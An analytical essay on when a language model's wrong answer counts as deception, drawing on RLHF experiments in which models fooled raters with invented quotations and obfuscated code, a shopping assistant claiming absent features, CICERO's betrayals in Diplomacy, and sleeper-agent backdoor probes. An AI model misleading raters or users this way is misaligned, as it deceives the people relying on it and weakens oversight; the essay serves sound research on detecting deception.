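# Telling Misleading Answers from Honest Errors by What a Language Model Knows

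## Why raters approve wrong answers, and why it matters what the model knew

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on human raters to score the models' answers or pick the better of two. Developers use these ratings both to measure a model and to train it. Raters sometimes accept a wrong output as right, which is called an approved error, and researchers disagree about when to call such an error a deception. Under one proposal, the knowledge condition, a wrong output is deceptive only if the model knew, or believed, that it was wrong. Otherwise it is an honest error, however persuasive it looked.

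*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of a wrong answer that a rater approved. The model had to answer a question about a long article by choosing whether redirecting funds towards open-access journals would improve publications overall or leave publishers with more money. It wrongly chose the second and supported it with text presented as quotations from the article, including invented statistics about gains of billions of dollars a year for national economies. The rater agreed with the answer, explaining that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

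A rater who approves a wrong answer can't tell from the text why the model gave it. The model may have been unable to work out the right answer and written plausible text around a guess. Or it may have had the right answer in some usable form and given the wrong one because training had rewarded persuasive text.

### Training a model on approval

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the training method at issue, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people will like. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF was behind the success of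 ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: *R\**, whether the output is correct; *R*<sup>human</sup>, the verdict of a rater with limited time; and *R*<sup>train</sup>, the automatic score that stands in for the rater during training. RLHF optimizes only *R*<sup>train</sup>. If raters tend to fall for confident argument, a reward model fitted to their verdicts will probably share the weakness, and the language model can then gain on *R*<sup>train</sup> and *R*<sup>human</sup> while *R\** does not improve. Wen and colleagues call this outcome "U-Sophistry". The U stands for "unintended", which means that the developers did not ask for misleading output, whatever the model itself knew.

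The algorithm reinforces whatever scores well, and a persuasive argument for a wrong answer scores well whether or not the model knew the right one.

### The 2024 experiment

Wen and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks. QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. For each question, the model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them. The models were Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. At seven billion parameters, they were small even in 2024, so the rates below are not a guide to current systems.

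For QuALITY, the team used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on human judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the other, more general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' replies. For programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters ran an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This crude score had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

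Thirty-five raters, all experienced readers and native English speakers, then judged the QuALITY answers. They had three minutes per answer, too little time to read the passage properly. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Approval rose after RLHF in all three settings, while correctness hardly changed.

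| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, where both models were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

In the first row the raters ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

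For the last column, Wen and colleagues counted false approvals only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, roughly a hundred in each setting. Otherwise, the rate might have changed because the trained model was failing on different questions. QuALITY offered one wrong option per question, so both versions gave the same wrong answer on these items and only the argument changed. The rise from 41.0% to 65.1% therefore measures how much more convincing the arguments became. It doesn't measure what share of all the model's errors raters would approve, or how often the model deceives them.

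Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three settings, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. Raters checking programs also worked slightly harder on the RLHF model's output, spending 558 seconds against 540 before RLHF and writing slightly more tests. The text itself had changed. Before RLHF, the model answering reading questions sometimes argued for one answer and then drifted into defending the other, which raters noticed. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was relevant. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and they passed the tests that raters wrote. One program passed all four of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS, and the rater was fully confident that it was correct.

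In a smaller follow-up, the team trained the models on *R\** itself. Correctness rose, and false approvals increased much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading output, but it does not show whether that reward had trained the models to withhold something they knew.

### A probe that found nothing

The same paper makes one attempt to examine the model's internals. A language model computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect some property, such as truth or lying, from the activations. They usually measure its success by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random lie above a random honest statement or, in this paper, a random wrong program above a random correct one. Chance is 0.5, or 50%.

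Researchers at Anthropic had already built probes for "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained with a backdoor so that a trigger in the prompt switches them to harmful behaviour, such as writing code with security holes. They trained the probes on generic pairs of exchanges, such as one where the assistant answers yes when asked whether it is doing something dangerous and one where it answers no. The probes reached an AUROC above 99%. Wen and colleagues adapted the method, replacing its linear readout with a small neural network and searching over layers and settings for the best result. Their probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the backdoored model but did little better than guessing on their own RLHF model.

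The null result is compatible with both a model that knew its programs were wrong and one that did not. If the model could not tell its wrong programs from its right ones, its activations contained no such distinction for a probe to detect. If it could, the distinction may have been represented in a form that this probe, trained on a few words about being a helpful AI, could not detect. The contrast with the backdoored model does not settle the matter, because that model is unusually easy to detect. Anthropic attributes its own success to how strongly the coming switch to bad behaviour stands out in a sleeper agent's activations, and ordinary RLHF installs no such switch. The experiment therefore shows that RLHF can produce misleading outputs, but it provides no evidence that the model knew they were wrong.

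### What the model had been given to read

A later re-examination bears on that question more than intended. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) checked the original code and found that RLHF training on QuALITY had cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that in 86 to 88% of cases the cut passage no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Even before RLHF, the released model answered "B" to 88.5% of the questions.

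Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but supplied full passages, used the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model write out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original run. When they put the cuts back and kept the other changes, accuracy fell sharply, but the original pattern of rising reward with falling accuracy did not return. Something besides the cuts must have contributed to it, perhaps the older model or the prompts.

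Their check covers only one of the three settings, and they ran no new trials with human raters. On the programming task they found a milder version of the problem, with roughly a third of the prompts cut short. They also accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. By their account, the original team said they left the information out by design, to realistically imitate raters who lack the time to check. That is a fair reply on realism, at least for the reward model. It is less convincing for the model under training, because a developer who wants right answers has good reason to show that model the missing text.

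The cut passages matter for the knowledge condition whoever wins that argument. A model that has seen a tenth of an article usually cannot know what the article implies. Even without the cuts, a QuALITY passage of average length would not have fit within Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens. Ignorance is therefore the likelier explanation for most of the wrong choices on QuALITY. The invented quotations are harder to classify. A model may not know the right answer but still have been given text that does not contain the quotation, so a single output may combine an honest error with a knowing falsehood. Nobody has shown that these outputs contained knowing falsehoods.

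In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had models act as shopping assistants with a private table of product features, while the buyer could see only the price. They compared models before and after RLHF aimed at the buyer's immediate satisfaction. When the table showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature the buyer wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and in 67.9% after. Missing information can't explain these false claims, because the model had the table in its prompt. When the table didn't mention the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the facts and used the probabilities of its answers as a measure of belief. They concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it. Having a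 fact in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model believes it, and the measure of belief is open to question. Still, this is a much better candidate for deception than the open-access answer.

### What follows for the remedy

The two experiments need different fixes. On QuALITY, the model needed the passage, and accuracy rose when Chandna and colleagues supplied it and used a stronger model. The shopping assistant already had the fact, so more information or ability would help little. Its reward has to change so that an honest "this product lacks that feature" scores at least as well as a pleasing falsehood. A reward for correctness, as in the follow-up by Wen and colleagues, addresses both faults by teaching the task and removing the incentive to persuade. That makes it an attractive remedy, but its success wouldn't show which fault the model had. The distinction also limits detection,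 because a probe for lying or a neutrally worded second question can expose an error only if the model has some grasp of the truth.

Where the model doesn't know the answer, developers can also give raters better help, though the kind of help matters. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. The participants could follow the explanations but could not solve the problems themselves. Calculated from the published accuracy figures, the acceptance rate for wrong answers was about 53% with no explanation, 58% with an argument for the answer, and 47% with arguments for and against it. Showing the model's full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 76% but did not help people catch wrong ones. With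 25 people in each group, gaps of five or six points are suggestive at most, but their direction agrees with other recent work. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of their own answers, cites further studies in which people found such explanations persuasive when the answer was wrong.

Raters cannot be relied on to tell whether a model that gave a wrong answer knew the right one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. In one condition, the model had instructions to argue for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. Participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, and they noticed that this assistant was often wrong. When asked to rate explanations for the errors on seven-point scales, they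 gave accidental error 5.7 and deliberate instruction to mislead 5.9. The model had in fact been instructed to mislead, and it could have answered correctly if prompted to. In a version without feedback on the answers, people did not learn to rely on the bad assistant less than on the good one.

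## The criterion stated exactly, and its rivals

The knowledge condition is the last part of a test with three parts. An output is deceptive if it is wrong, if the rater approved it, and if the model believed it was wrong when it produced it. In symbols,

*D* = *W* ∧ *A* ∧ *Bel*(*W* | *C*),

where *W* means that the output is wrong, *A* that the rater approved it, and *Bel*(*W* | *C*) that the model believed *W* in the context *C*. The context is everything the model had to work from when it began its answer: instructions, documents, earlier conversation and any reasoning it had already written. The three parts can vary independently, which gives eight cases, and only one of them is deception.

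| Output | Rater's verdict | Model believed it wrong | Model did not believe it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Approved | Deception | Honest error that slipped through |
| Wrong | Rejected | Failed attempt to pass off a falsehood | Honest error, caught |
| Correct | Approved | Intended falsehood that happens to be true | Good answer |
| Correct | Rejected | The same, disbelieved | Good answer, wrongly rejected |

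The first clause removes the lower half of the table, including lies that happen to be true, like the one in Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how a prisoner who believes that his comrade is hiding with cousins tells his interrogators that the man is in the cemetery. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. A developer can ignore such cases when looking only for wrong answers that got past the raters, but not when trying to find out whether a model lies.

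The approval clause excludes failed attempts to deceive. This fits ordinary usage, in which "deceive" implies success and "lie" does not. But it also makes the count depend on the raters. If raters had twice as much time, they would catch more of the same answers, and the model would look less deceptive without having changed. The clause therefore belongs in a measure of the harm done through approved errors, but it should be dropped when the aim is to compare models' honesty.

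Only the third clause needs evidence from outside the output and the verdict. It requires the model to believe that the output is wrong, though some philosophers now hold that a person lies only by saying what they *know* to be false. Marsili attacks that view in *Lying* with a series of counterexamples. The dispute matters little here because the first clause already requires the output to be wrong. A model that believes it wrong therefore has a true belief, and requiring knowledge would add little beyond good grounds for that belief.

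### Definitions that depend on belief

The traditional definition of lying, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the person believe it to be true. Mahon's version is slightly wider, since the speaker may instead intend the hearer to believe that the speaker believes the statement. Neither version requires the statement to be false or the hearer to be deceived. Unlike the three-part test, both require an intention to deceive.

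Many philosophers would also drop that intention. One of their examples is a witness who gives false testimony out of fear of the defendant, without expecting or wanting anyone to believe it. Most people would still call this a lie. Dropping the intention also makes the test more practical for language models, because showing intent requires showing that the model had some representation of what the rater would come to believe and used it, which is harder than showing what the model believed about the answer. But without the intention requirement, the test cannot distinguish a model's own aim from one it was given. When Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-4.5 to argue for wrong answers, any such answer that the model believed wrong and a student accepted would have met all three clauses, although the experimenters supplied the aim.

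In *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of honesty under pressure, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement *S* that differs from the model's belief *B*, with the intent that a receiver believe *S*. They build the intent into the situations, for example by asking for a press statement that an audience might trust, and do not check for it separately. A belief is an answer the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood. Inaccuracy is a separate fault, which occurs when *B* is false. A model that sincerely states a false belief is therefore inaccurate but honest, while one that abandons a false belief under pressure and happens to state the truth counts as lying under this definition.

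*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks for knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing them to be false. The definition does not involve intent, and a knowing falsehood can be true by accident. Formally, a response contains a knowing falsehood if the model believes, given the context, that at least one of the statements asserted in the response is false. Since nobody can observe belief directly, the paper counts a model as believing a statement *s* if any one of the following holds.

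- The context contains clear evidence for *s*, such as the result of a search the model has just run.
- The context contains an incentive to deny *s* that the model's training would lead one to expect it to follow, and the model asserts *s* with high probability after the smallest edit that removes the incentive.
- The model performed well on training text that it could not have predicted well without absorbing *s*.

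The shopping assistant in the study by Liang and colleagues fits the first route, because the table in its prompt showed that the product lacked the feature. Hollinsworth and colleagues call such falsehoods contextual, since a reader can identify them from the transcript alone. They call the others introspective. If two models give the same denial of having a hidden goal, but only one was trained to have it, that one is lying and the other is honest.

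These routes make the definition usable but create two problems. Under the first route, a model that misread the search result would be judged to have told a knowing falsehood when it had made a mistake. The routes can also conflict. Suppose a model's training text named one person as head of a company and a search now returns the name of a successor. Read literally, the definition implies that the model believes both, so either answer would be a knowing falsehood. Any sensible evaluator would go by the newer evidence, but that requires a judgement about what the model believes, which the definition was meant to make unnecessary.

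The phrase "when it produced it" also matters. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) require the model to know that it is lying in the context where it lies, whereas earlier work accepted a contrary belief in any context. Their example is a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying if it still believes that the sky is blue. But it may have come to believe the claim, or have learned the sentence as a reflex with no sense of asserting anything false.

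The three-part test needs the stricter reading, because a model that would answer a different prompt correctly at another time has not necessarily misled the current rater knowingly. But the strict reading is hard to apply. Hollinsworth and colleagues' second route defines belief in one context by what the model does in an edited version of that context. Cooney and colleagues themselves, in their tests with prompted lies, treat a correct answer to a neutral prompt as evidence of belief, and they concede that a role-playing prompt may cause a model to sincerely adopt the false belief.

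### Definitions that depend on results

A rival criterion does not require the system to literally have beliefs or goals. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count a system as deceptive when it systematically leads people to believe falsehoods and this serves some end other than telling the truth. Evaluators look for a regular pattern of behaviour that leaves people with false beliefs, and check whether what the system was trained to achieve, such as winning a game or pleasing a user, explains the pattern.

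Their chief example is CICERO, a system that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, told England that it would defend England there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. We can describe this and warn people about it without deciding whether CICERO believed anything.

The case for this approach is strong. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, but the false beliefs they cause in people do harm either way. Park and colleagues also show that their definition survives quite different views of what a model is. If models only play roles, some of the roles are deceptive, and developers need to know when a model takes one on. If models merely predict the next word without understanding it, some of their predictions still leave readers with false beliefs, and researchers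 can check which by asking the readers. Park and colleagues find good arguments for attributing beliefs to models in functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour, but they don't want their definition to depend on whether models have beliefs.

A definition in terms of results also avoids a difficulty that Cooney and colleagues describe in their own approach. To test a lie detector, researchers need examples in which they are certain that the model believes the opposite of what it states, and showing this is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore study only lies that some method can already expose.

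By Park and colleagues' definition, the model in the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues deceived its raters, whether or not the passages were cut. The rise in approved errors after RLHF is a pattern of false beliefs explained by the pursuit of something other than truth. Under the knowledge condition, most of the same choices were probably honest errors.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *From Hallucination to Scheming* that they follow Park and colleagues, but their definition omits the clause about an outcome other than truth. They define deception as producing outputs that systematically induce or maintain false beliefs. A model's habit of inventing citations therefore qualifies, whatever caused it. A 2025 survey whose main title is also *AI Deception* has a narrower definition, in which systems deceive when they induce false beliefs "to secure self-beneficial outcomes". This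 again raises the question of what could count as a benefit to the system itself.

| Definition | Speaker must believe the statement false | Intent to deceive | Statement must be false | Someone must be misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional definition of lying | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ren and colleagues | Must depart from belief | Assumed from the situation | No | No |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
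| Cooney and colleagues | Yes, in that context | No | Yes | No |
| Park and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, as a pattern |
| Shi and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, as a pattern |
| Three-part test | Yes, in that context | No | Yes | Yes, the rater |

The definitions based on results are obviously too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes the dictionary's "to cause to believe what is false" for the same reason, since under that definition a white object deceives people when it looks red in a certain light. Park and colleagues avoid this problem with their clause about other outcomes, but Shi and colleagues mostly do not. A second limit is that "systematically" describes a pattern, and a single well-timed lie may not belong to one. The term therefore can't settle whether a particular answer was deceptive.

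What happened inside the model also matters when someone has to fix the problem. Shi and colleagues imagine a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The same answer could have three explanations. The model may have lacked accurate information and written something plausible. It may have had mixed or negative evidence and agreed with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the false belief serves. They call the first two cases behavioural deception, which better training signals can reduce, and the third strategic deception, which calls for limits on what the model pursues. To call a case strategic, they want evidence that the model has an objective, that it represents misleading the person as advancing that objective, and that the output was chosen for that reason.

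Their dividing line differs from the knowledge condition. A model that has the negative evidence and agrees anyway may well believe its statement is false, which would make the answer a knowing falsehood. Yet it falls on the behavioural side, along with the model that did not know the statement was false. This is the wrong grouping for the remedies discussed earlier, because supplying the clinical evidence would help the ignorant model but not the agreeable one.

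The knowledge condition also has a serious gap, because an evaluator may find no evidence of belief. Such a case should stay open. If it were counted as an honest error, a model whose knowledge is hard to read would look honest by default. Cooney and colleagues note that developers want to stop harmful behaviour whatever the model believes, and a definition in terms of results serves that purpose well. Belief matters more for prediction. One bad action may be a slip that will not recur, but evidence that the model also held a harmful goal is a reason to expect more bad actions.

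### Misleading truths and invented evidence

A speaker can mislead without stating anything false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a remark a palter, and most do not class it as a lie.

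If "wrong" refers to the literal sentence, a palter, which is a true statement that misleads, fails the first clause of the three-part test and so isn't counted as deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude misleading truths, and Ren and colleagues leave out deception by withholding information. Only the definitions based on results cover both. This gap is large in practice. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test for fabricated content, but 18% test for omission and three touch on true statements that mislead. One could repair the test by asking whether the rater came away with a false belief that the model expected to produce, but that would bring back the model's view of its audience, which dropping intent had avoided. It seems better to keep the test narrow and describe it as a test for falsehoods.

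The test needs a different repair to handle invented evidence for a correct answer. Suppose a model picks the right option in a reading test and supports it with a quotation that it made up. The output as a whole is judged correct, so the test does not flag it, and a rater who approves the answer is right about the answer. But the rater may now falsely believe that the quotation appears in the article. Hollinsworth and colleagues handle this by judging each asserted statement, so that one knowing falsehood is enough. The three-part test should do the same, and count a statement as "approved" only if the rater accepted that particular statement.

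Even when statements are judged separately, an invented quotation is a lie only if the model believed that the quotation was not in the article. Shi and colleagues treat the made-up citation as the standard case of behavioural deception, produced because training rewarded text that looks like a citation. Cooney and colleagues, by contrast, trained a model to fabricate citations on questions about AI safety, to reason about doing so, and to deny it when asked. The references in a single answer might look alike in both cases.

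### Asserting without any belief

The right-hand column of the first table covers both sincere mistakes and cases where the model has no view about its answer. Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* gives the classic account of the human version of the second case. He discusses a story told by Fania Pascal. After having her tonsils out, she told the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over, and he replied in disgust that she did not know how such a dog feels. On Frankfurt's reading, Pascal was not lying, because she did not believe her description was false, but she did not believe it was true either. Her fault was that she was not trying to get it right. Frankfurt takes this indifference to how things are as the essence of bullshit.

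Liang and colleagues apply the idea to language models and argue that RLHF moves their outputs towards such indifference. If they are right, much of what looks like deception after RLHF would fail the third clause because there would be no belief for the statement to contradict, though "honest error" would still be a poor name for it.

Some philosophers would widen the clause to cover these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that people who have no opinion on a matter lie if they assert something about it without qualification. It also gives an example of deception in which Michael has no idea what condition a bridge is in but convinces Gertrude that it is safe. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her. On this wider view, the clause would read "did not believe it right" instead of "believed it wrong".

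That small change of wording would classify every confident guess that got past a rater as deception, leaving only answers the model sincerely believed as honest errors. It would also make it harder to distinguish a model that needs information from one that needs a different incentive, since a guessing model may need both. Keeping indifference as a third category preserves more information. Ren and colleagues similarly record "no belief" separately from lying, and the law treats recklessness as an intermediate category.

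A model that is guessing can still knowingly say something false about itself. Frankfurt observes that a successful lie about the money in one's pocket deceives the victim about both the money and what the liar believes. If a model writes that it is certain of an answer while believing that it is guessing, its claim to certainty is false and it believes the claim is false, even though it neither believes nor disbelieves the answer. Evaluators who judge each statement separately can record the claim as deceptive and the answer as a guess.

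### Partial belief

Belief also comes in degrees, which philosophers express as credences, numbers from 0 (certain that a statement is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili gives the example of Kermit, who has a credence of 0.25 that there are chocolate cookies in the jar and tells Elmo that there are. Kermit does not fully believe the statement is false, so under a strict belief requirement he would not be lying, yet he seems to be. Marsili proposes that speakers lie when they are more confident that what they assert is false than that it is true, which in effect means when their credence in it is below 0.5.

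Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, objects to defining lying by any threshold on the speaker's credence. He compares this to defining theft as taking property worth at least $100, which doesn't explain why taking $40 is any different. On his account, lying is wrong because of the risk it imposes on the hearer. He proposes that a speaker lies only if they expect a trusting hearer to end up with a less accurate credence than before.

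The arithmetic is simple if one measures inaccuracy by squared error, one common rule among several that would suit Krauss. Let *p* be the speaker's credence, and let the hearer move from *h*₀ to *h*₁. By the speaker's lights, the expected damage is

(*h*₁ − *p*)² − (*h*₀ − *p*)².

Krauss imagines a speaker with credence 0.51 who flatly asserts the statement to a hearer at 0.5, and the hearer moves to 0.8. The damage is 0.29² − 0.01², or about 0.08. If the speaker's credence is 0.1 and the hearer moves the same way, the damage is 0.7² − 0.4², or 0.33. Krauss thinks both speakers commit the same wrong to different degrees. Marsili thinks only the second speaker lies, because the first thinks the statement slightly more likely true than false.

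Marsili's reply to Krauss includes a counterexample that matters for chatbots. Suppose Kermit is certain that there are cookies in the jar, knows that Elmo is already certain that there are none, and tells Elmo that there are none. Kermit is plainly lying, but Elmo's credence does not change, so the expected damage is zero and by Krauss's requirement Kermit is not lying. A model that knowingly agrees with a user's settled false belief is in Kermit's position. A criterion for misleading answers that excluded this kind of flattery would fail to detect one of the main things it is meant to detect.

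Marsili's standard also has an awkward consequence when a test forces a model to choose. On a question with four options, a model might give its top choice a credence of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. If it flatly states its best guess, which is more likely false than true, it lies by this standard even though it is doing the best it can. This can't happen with two options, as in the reading test of Wen and colleagues, because the top choice never falls below 0.5. The number of lies would thus depend partly on the number of options. The natural solution is to treat a forced choice as a selection rather than an assertion, and to apply the standard to what the model adds in its own words. At a credence of 0.4, "My best guess is C" would be truthful, but "the article clearly shows C" would not. Marsili accordingly discusses hedged and reinforced assertions separately in *Lying and Certainty*.

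For the three-part test, 0.5 is a defensible place to draw the line if the model asserts its answer outright, but the distance from the line is also worth recording. Marsili holds that a lie is a more serious breach of sincerity the more certain the speaker is that the statement is false. Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, in *Lying, more or less*, use computer simulations to explore how to grade the severity of such partial lies. Approved answers with credences of 0.45 and 0.01 both fall on the lying side, but a small error in measuring the model's credence could move the first across the line and would hardly affect how the second is classified.

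## What it means for a language model to believe something

A test that depends on what a model believed needs an account of belief that can apply to a machine. Philosophers offer two main accounts, and they differ over what counts as decisive evidence.

### Prediction or inner state

The interpretive account comes mainly from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a strategy for predicting behaviour in which an observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. If this works reliably over a wide range of behaviour, the system is a believer, and its beliefs are the ones in the most predictive interpretation. Describing a lectern as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wanting to stay there predicts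 nothing we did not already know. But assuming that a chess computer wants to protect its rook is often the only practical way to predict its next move.

Dennett first attributes beliefs to people based on what they have been exposed to, since people normally come to know the relevant facts in front of them. If someone watched a gun being loaded, we would not readily believe them if they said they didn't know it was loaded. The same reasoning supports saying that the shopping assistant tested by Liang and colleagues believed what was in its table.

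On the representational account, a belief is an internal state that stands for a fact and plays a certain role, such as being available for inference and for choosing means to an end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept this account. The entry illustrates the disagreement between representationalists and interpretationists with Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. His behaviour makes it natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. An interpretationist can attribute the belief on that basis alone, while a representationalist would need to know whether anything inside him stands for that fact.

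On the interpretive account, a model's behaviour determines whether it lied, including what it would do in situations nobody has tried. If no possible behaviour would reveal a belief contrary to what the model said, it has no such belief and did not lie. On the representational account, an internal state can show that a model lied even though its behaviour is perfectly consistent, or that it did not lie even though its behaviour suggests it did.

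### Four standards for a belief inside the model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recommend looking for beliefs inside the model, for practical reasons. Economists can elicit people's beliefs by offering bets, but a model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number in a model, and they have no such access to a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, each a matter of degree, for deciding whether an internal pattern, typically one found by a probe, counts as a belief.

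Accuracy requires the pattern to distinguish true statements from false ones on questions where the model should know the answer. A pattern fails if it marks "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" the same way. Researchers can test this only on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online.

Coherence requires the pattern to roughly follow logic and probability and to stay the same when a statement is rephrased. A pattern fails if it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false. Some early probes failed similarly when researchers added "not". Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because a pattern that tracked what most Westerners believe could pass it.

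Uniformity requires one method of decoding to work across subjects, so a pattern that works for comparisons of numbers but not for the locations of cities fails it. This standard is important for approved errors because raters tend to approve wrong answers to questions that are hard to check, and a probe validated on capital cities reveals little about those questions unless the model represents truth in the same way for both. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that uniformity is partly for the researcher's convenience. A model could track truth in a different way for each subject and still in some sense have beliefs.

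The last standard, use, requires the model to draw on the pattern when it produces text. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy day, and researchers alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was using the pattern, but if it still recommends the umbrella, the pattern fails the standard. Lying makes use harder to test because true beliefs help both honest and deceptive models but lead them to write different things. Researchers therefore need some idea of the model's aim before they can decide what counts as proper use.

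### Whether a model ought to be consistent

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) considers whether a model that contradicts itself is irrational, as a person with contradictory beliefs would be, or is like a toaster, to which norms of rationality do not apply. It argues that a belief is a state whose standard of correctness is truth. If you are not the head chef of a French restaurant, believing that you are is a mistake, but imagining it is not. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are correct when they help predict text, and much of that text contradicts itself. Such a model may carry information about the world, as a dictionary or tracks in the snow do, without believing anything. Fine-tuning for truthfulness can make truth the standard for its states, and then the norms of coherence apply.

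One argument for probabilistic coherence uses the Brier score, the sum of squared distances between credences and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), where lower is better. Suppose a model has credence 0.6 in a statement and also 0.6 in its negation. Whichever is true, its score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50. A system that aims at accuracy therefore has reason to avoid incoherent credences, whatever the facts are.

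The argument's weak point is its claim that RLHF makes a model's states aim at truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may reward what the rater thinks is true, and the reward models in the QuALITY experiment had no way to check the truth. By the same reasoning, such training might produce states that aim at approval instead, although other stages of training could still make them aim at truth.

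How coherent models are in practice is a separate, empirical question. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models revise their credences more consistently with Bayes' theorem. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes to estimate probabilities in 12 models. The estimates were rarely exactly coherent, but the median adjustments needed to make them coherent were small, between 0.015 and 0.062 in three subject areas.

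Dies and colleagues also measured how well a belief holds up alongside the other statements a model accepts or leaves open. They scored each belief by the share of those statements that leave its probability above a threshold when the model takes them as given. For example, a model may support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes the Oslo belief more fragile. Among beliefs of similar strength, those with lower scores shifted more on average under repeated challenge in 83.3% of model and subject combinations. This link to behaviour is encouraging because coherence among a probe's estimates could partly reflect the probe rather than the model.

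### A thinner notion of belief

*Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Thormann, 2026) tries to keep the useful part of the concept of belief without the features specific to humans. It defines a generalized belief that *p* and a generalized desire for *q* as states that together function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is true. They must also combine flexibly, so that replacing either with a sufficiently different one changes the behaviour. States have this function if they exist because causing such behaviour was useful in training, or because a designer intended them to cause it.

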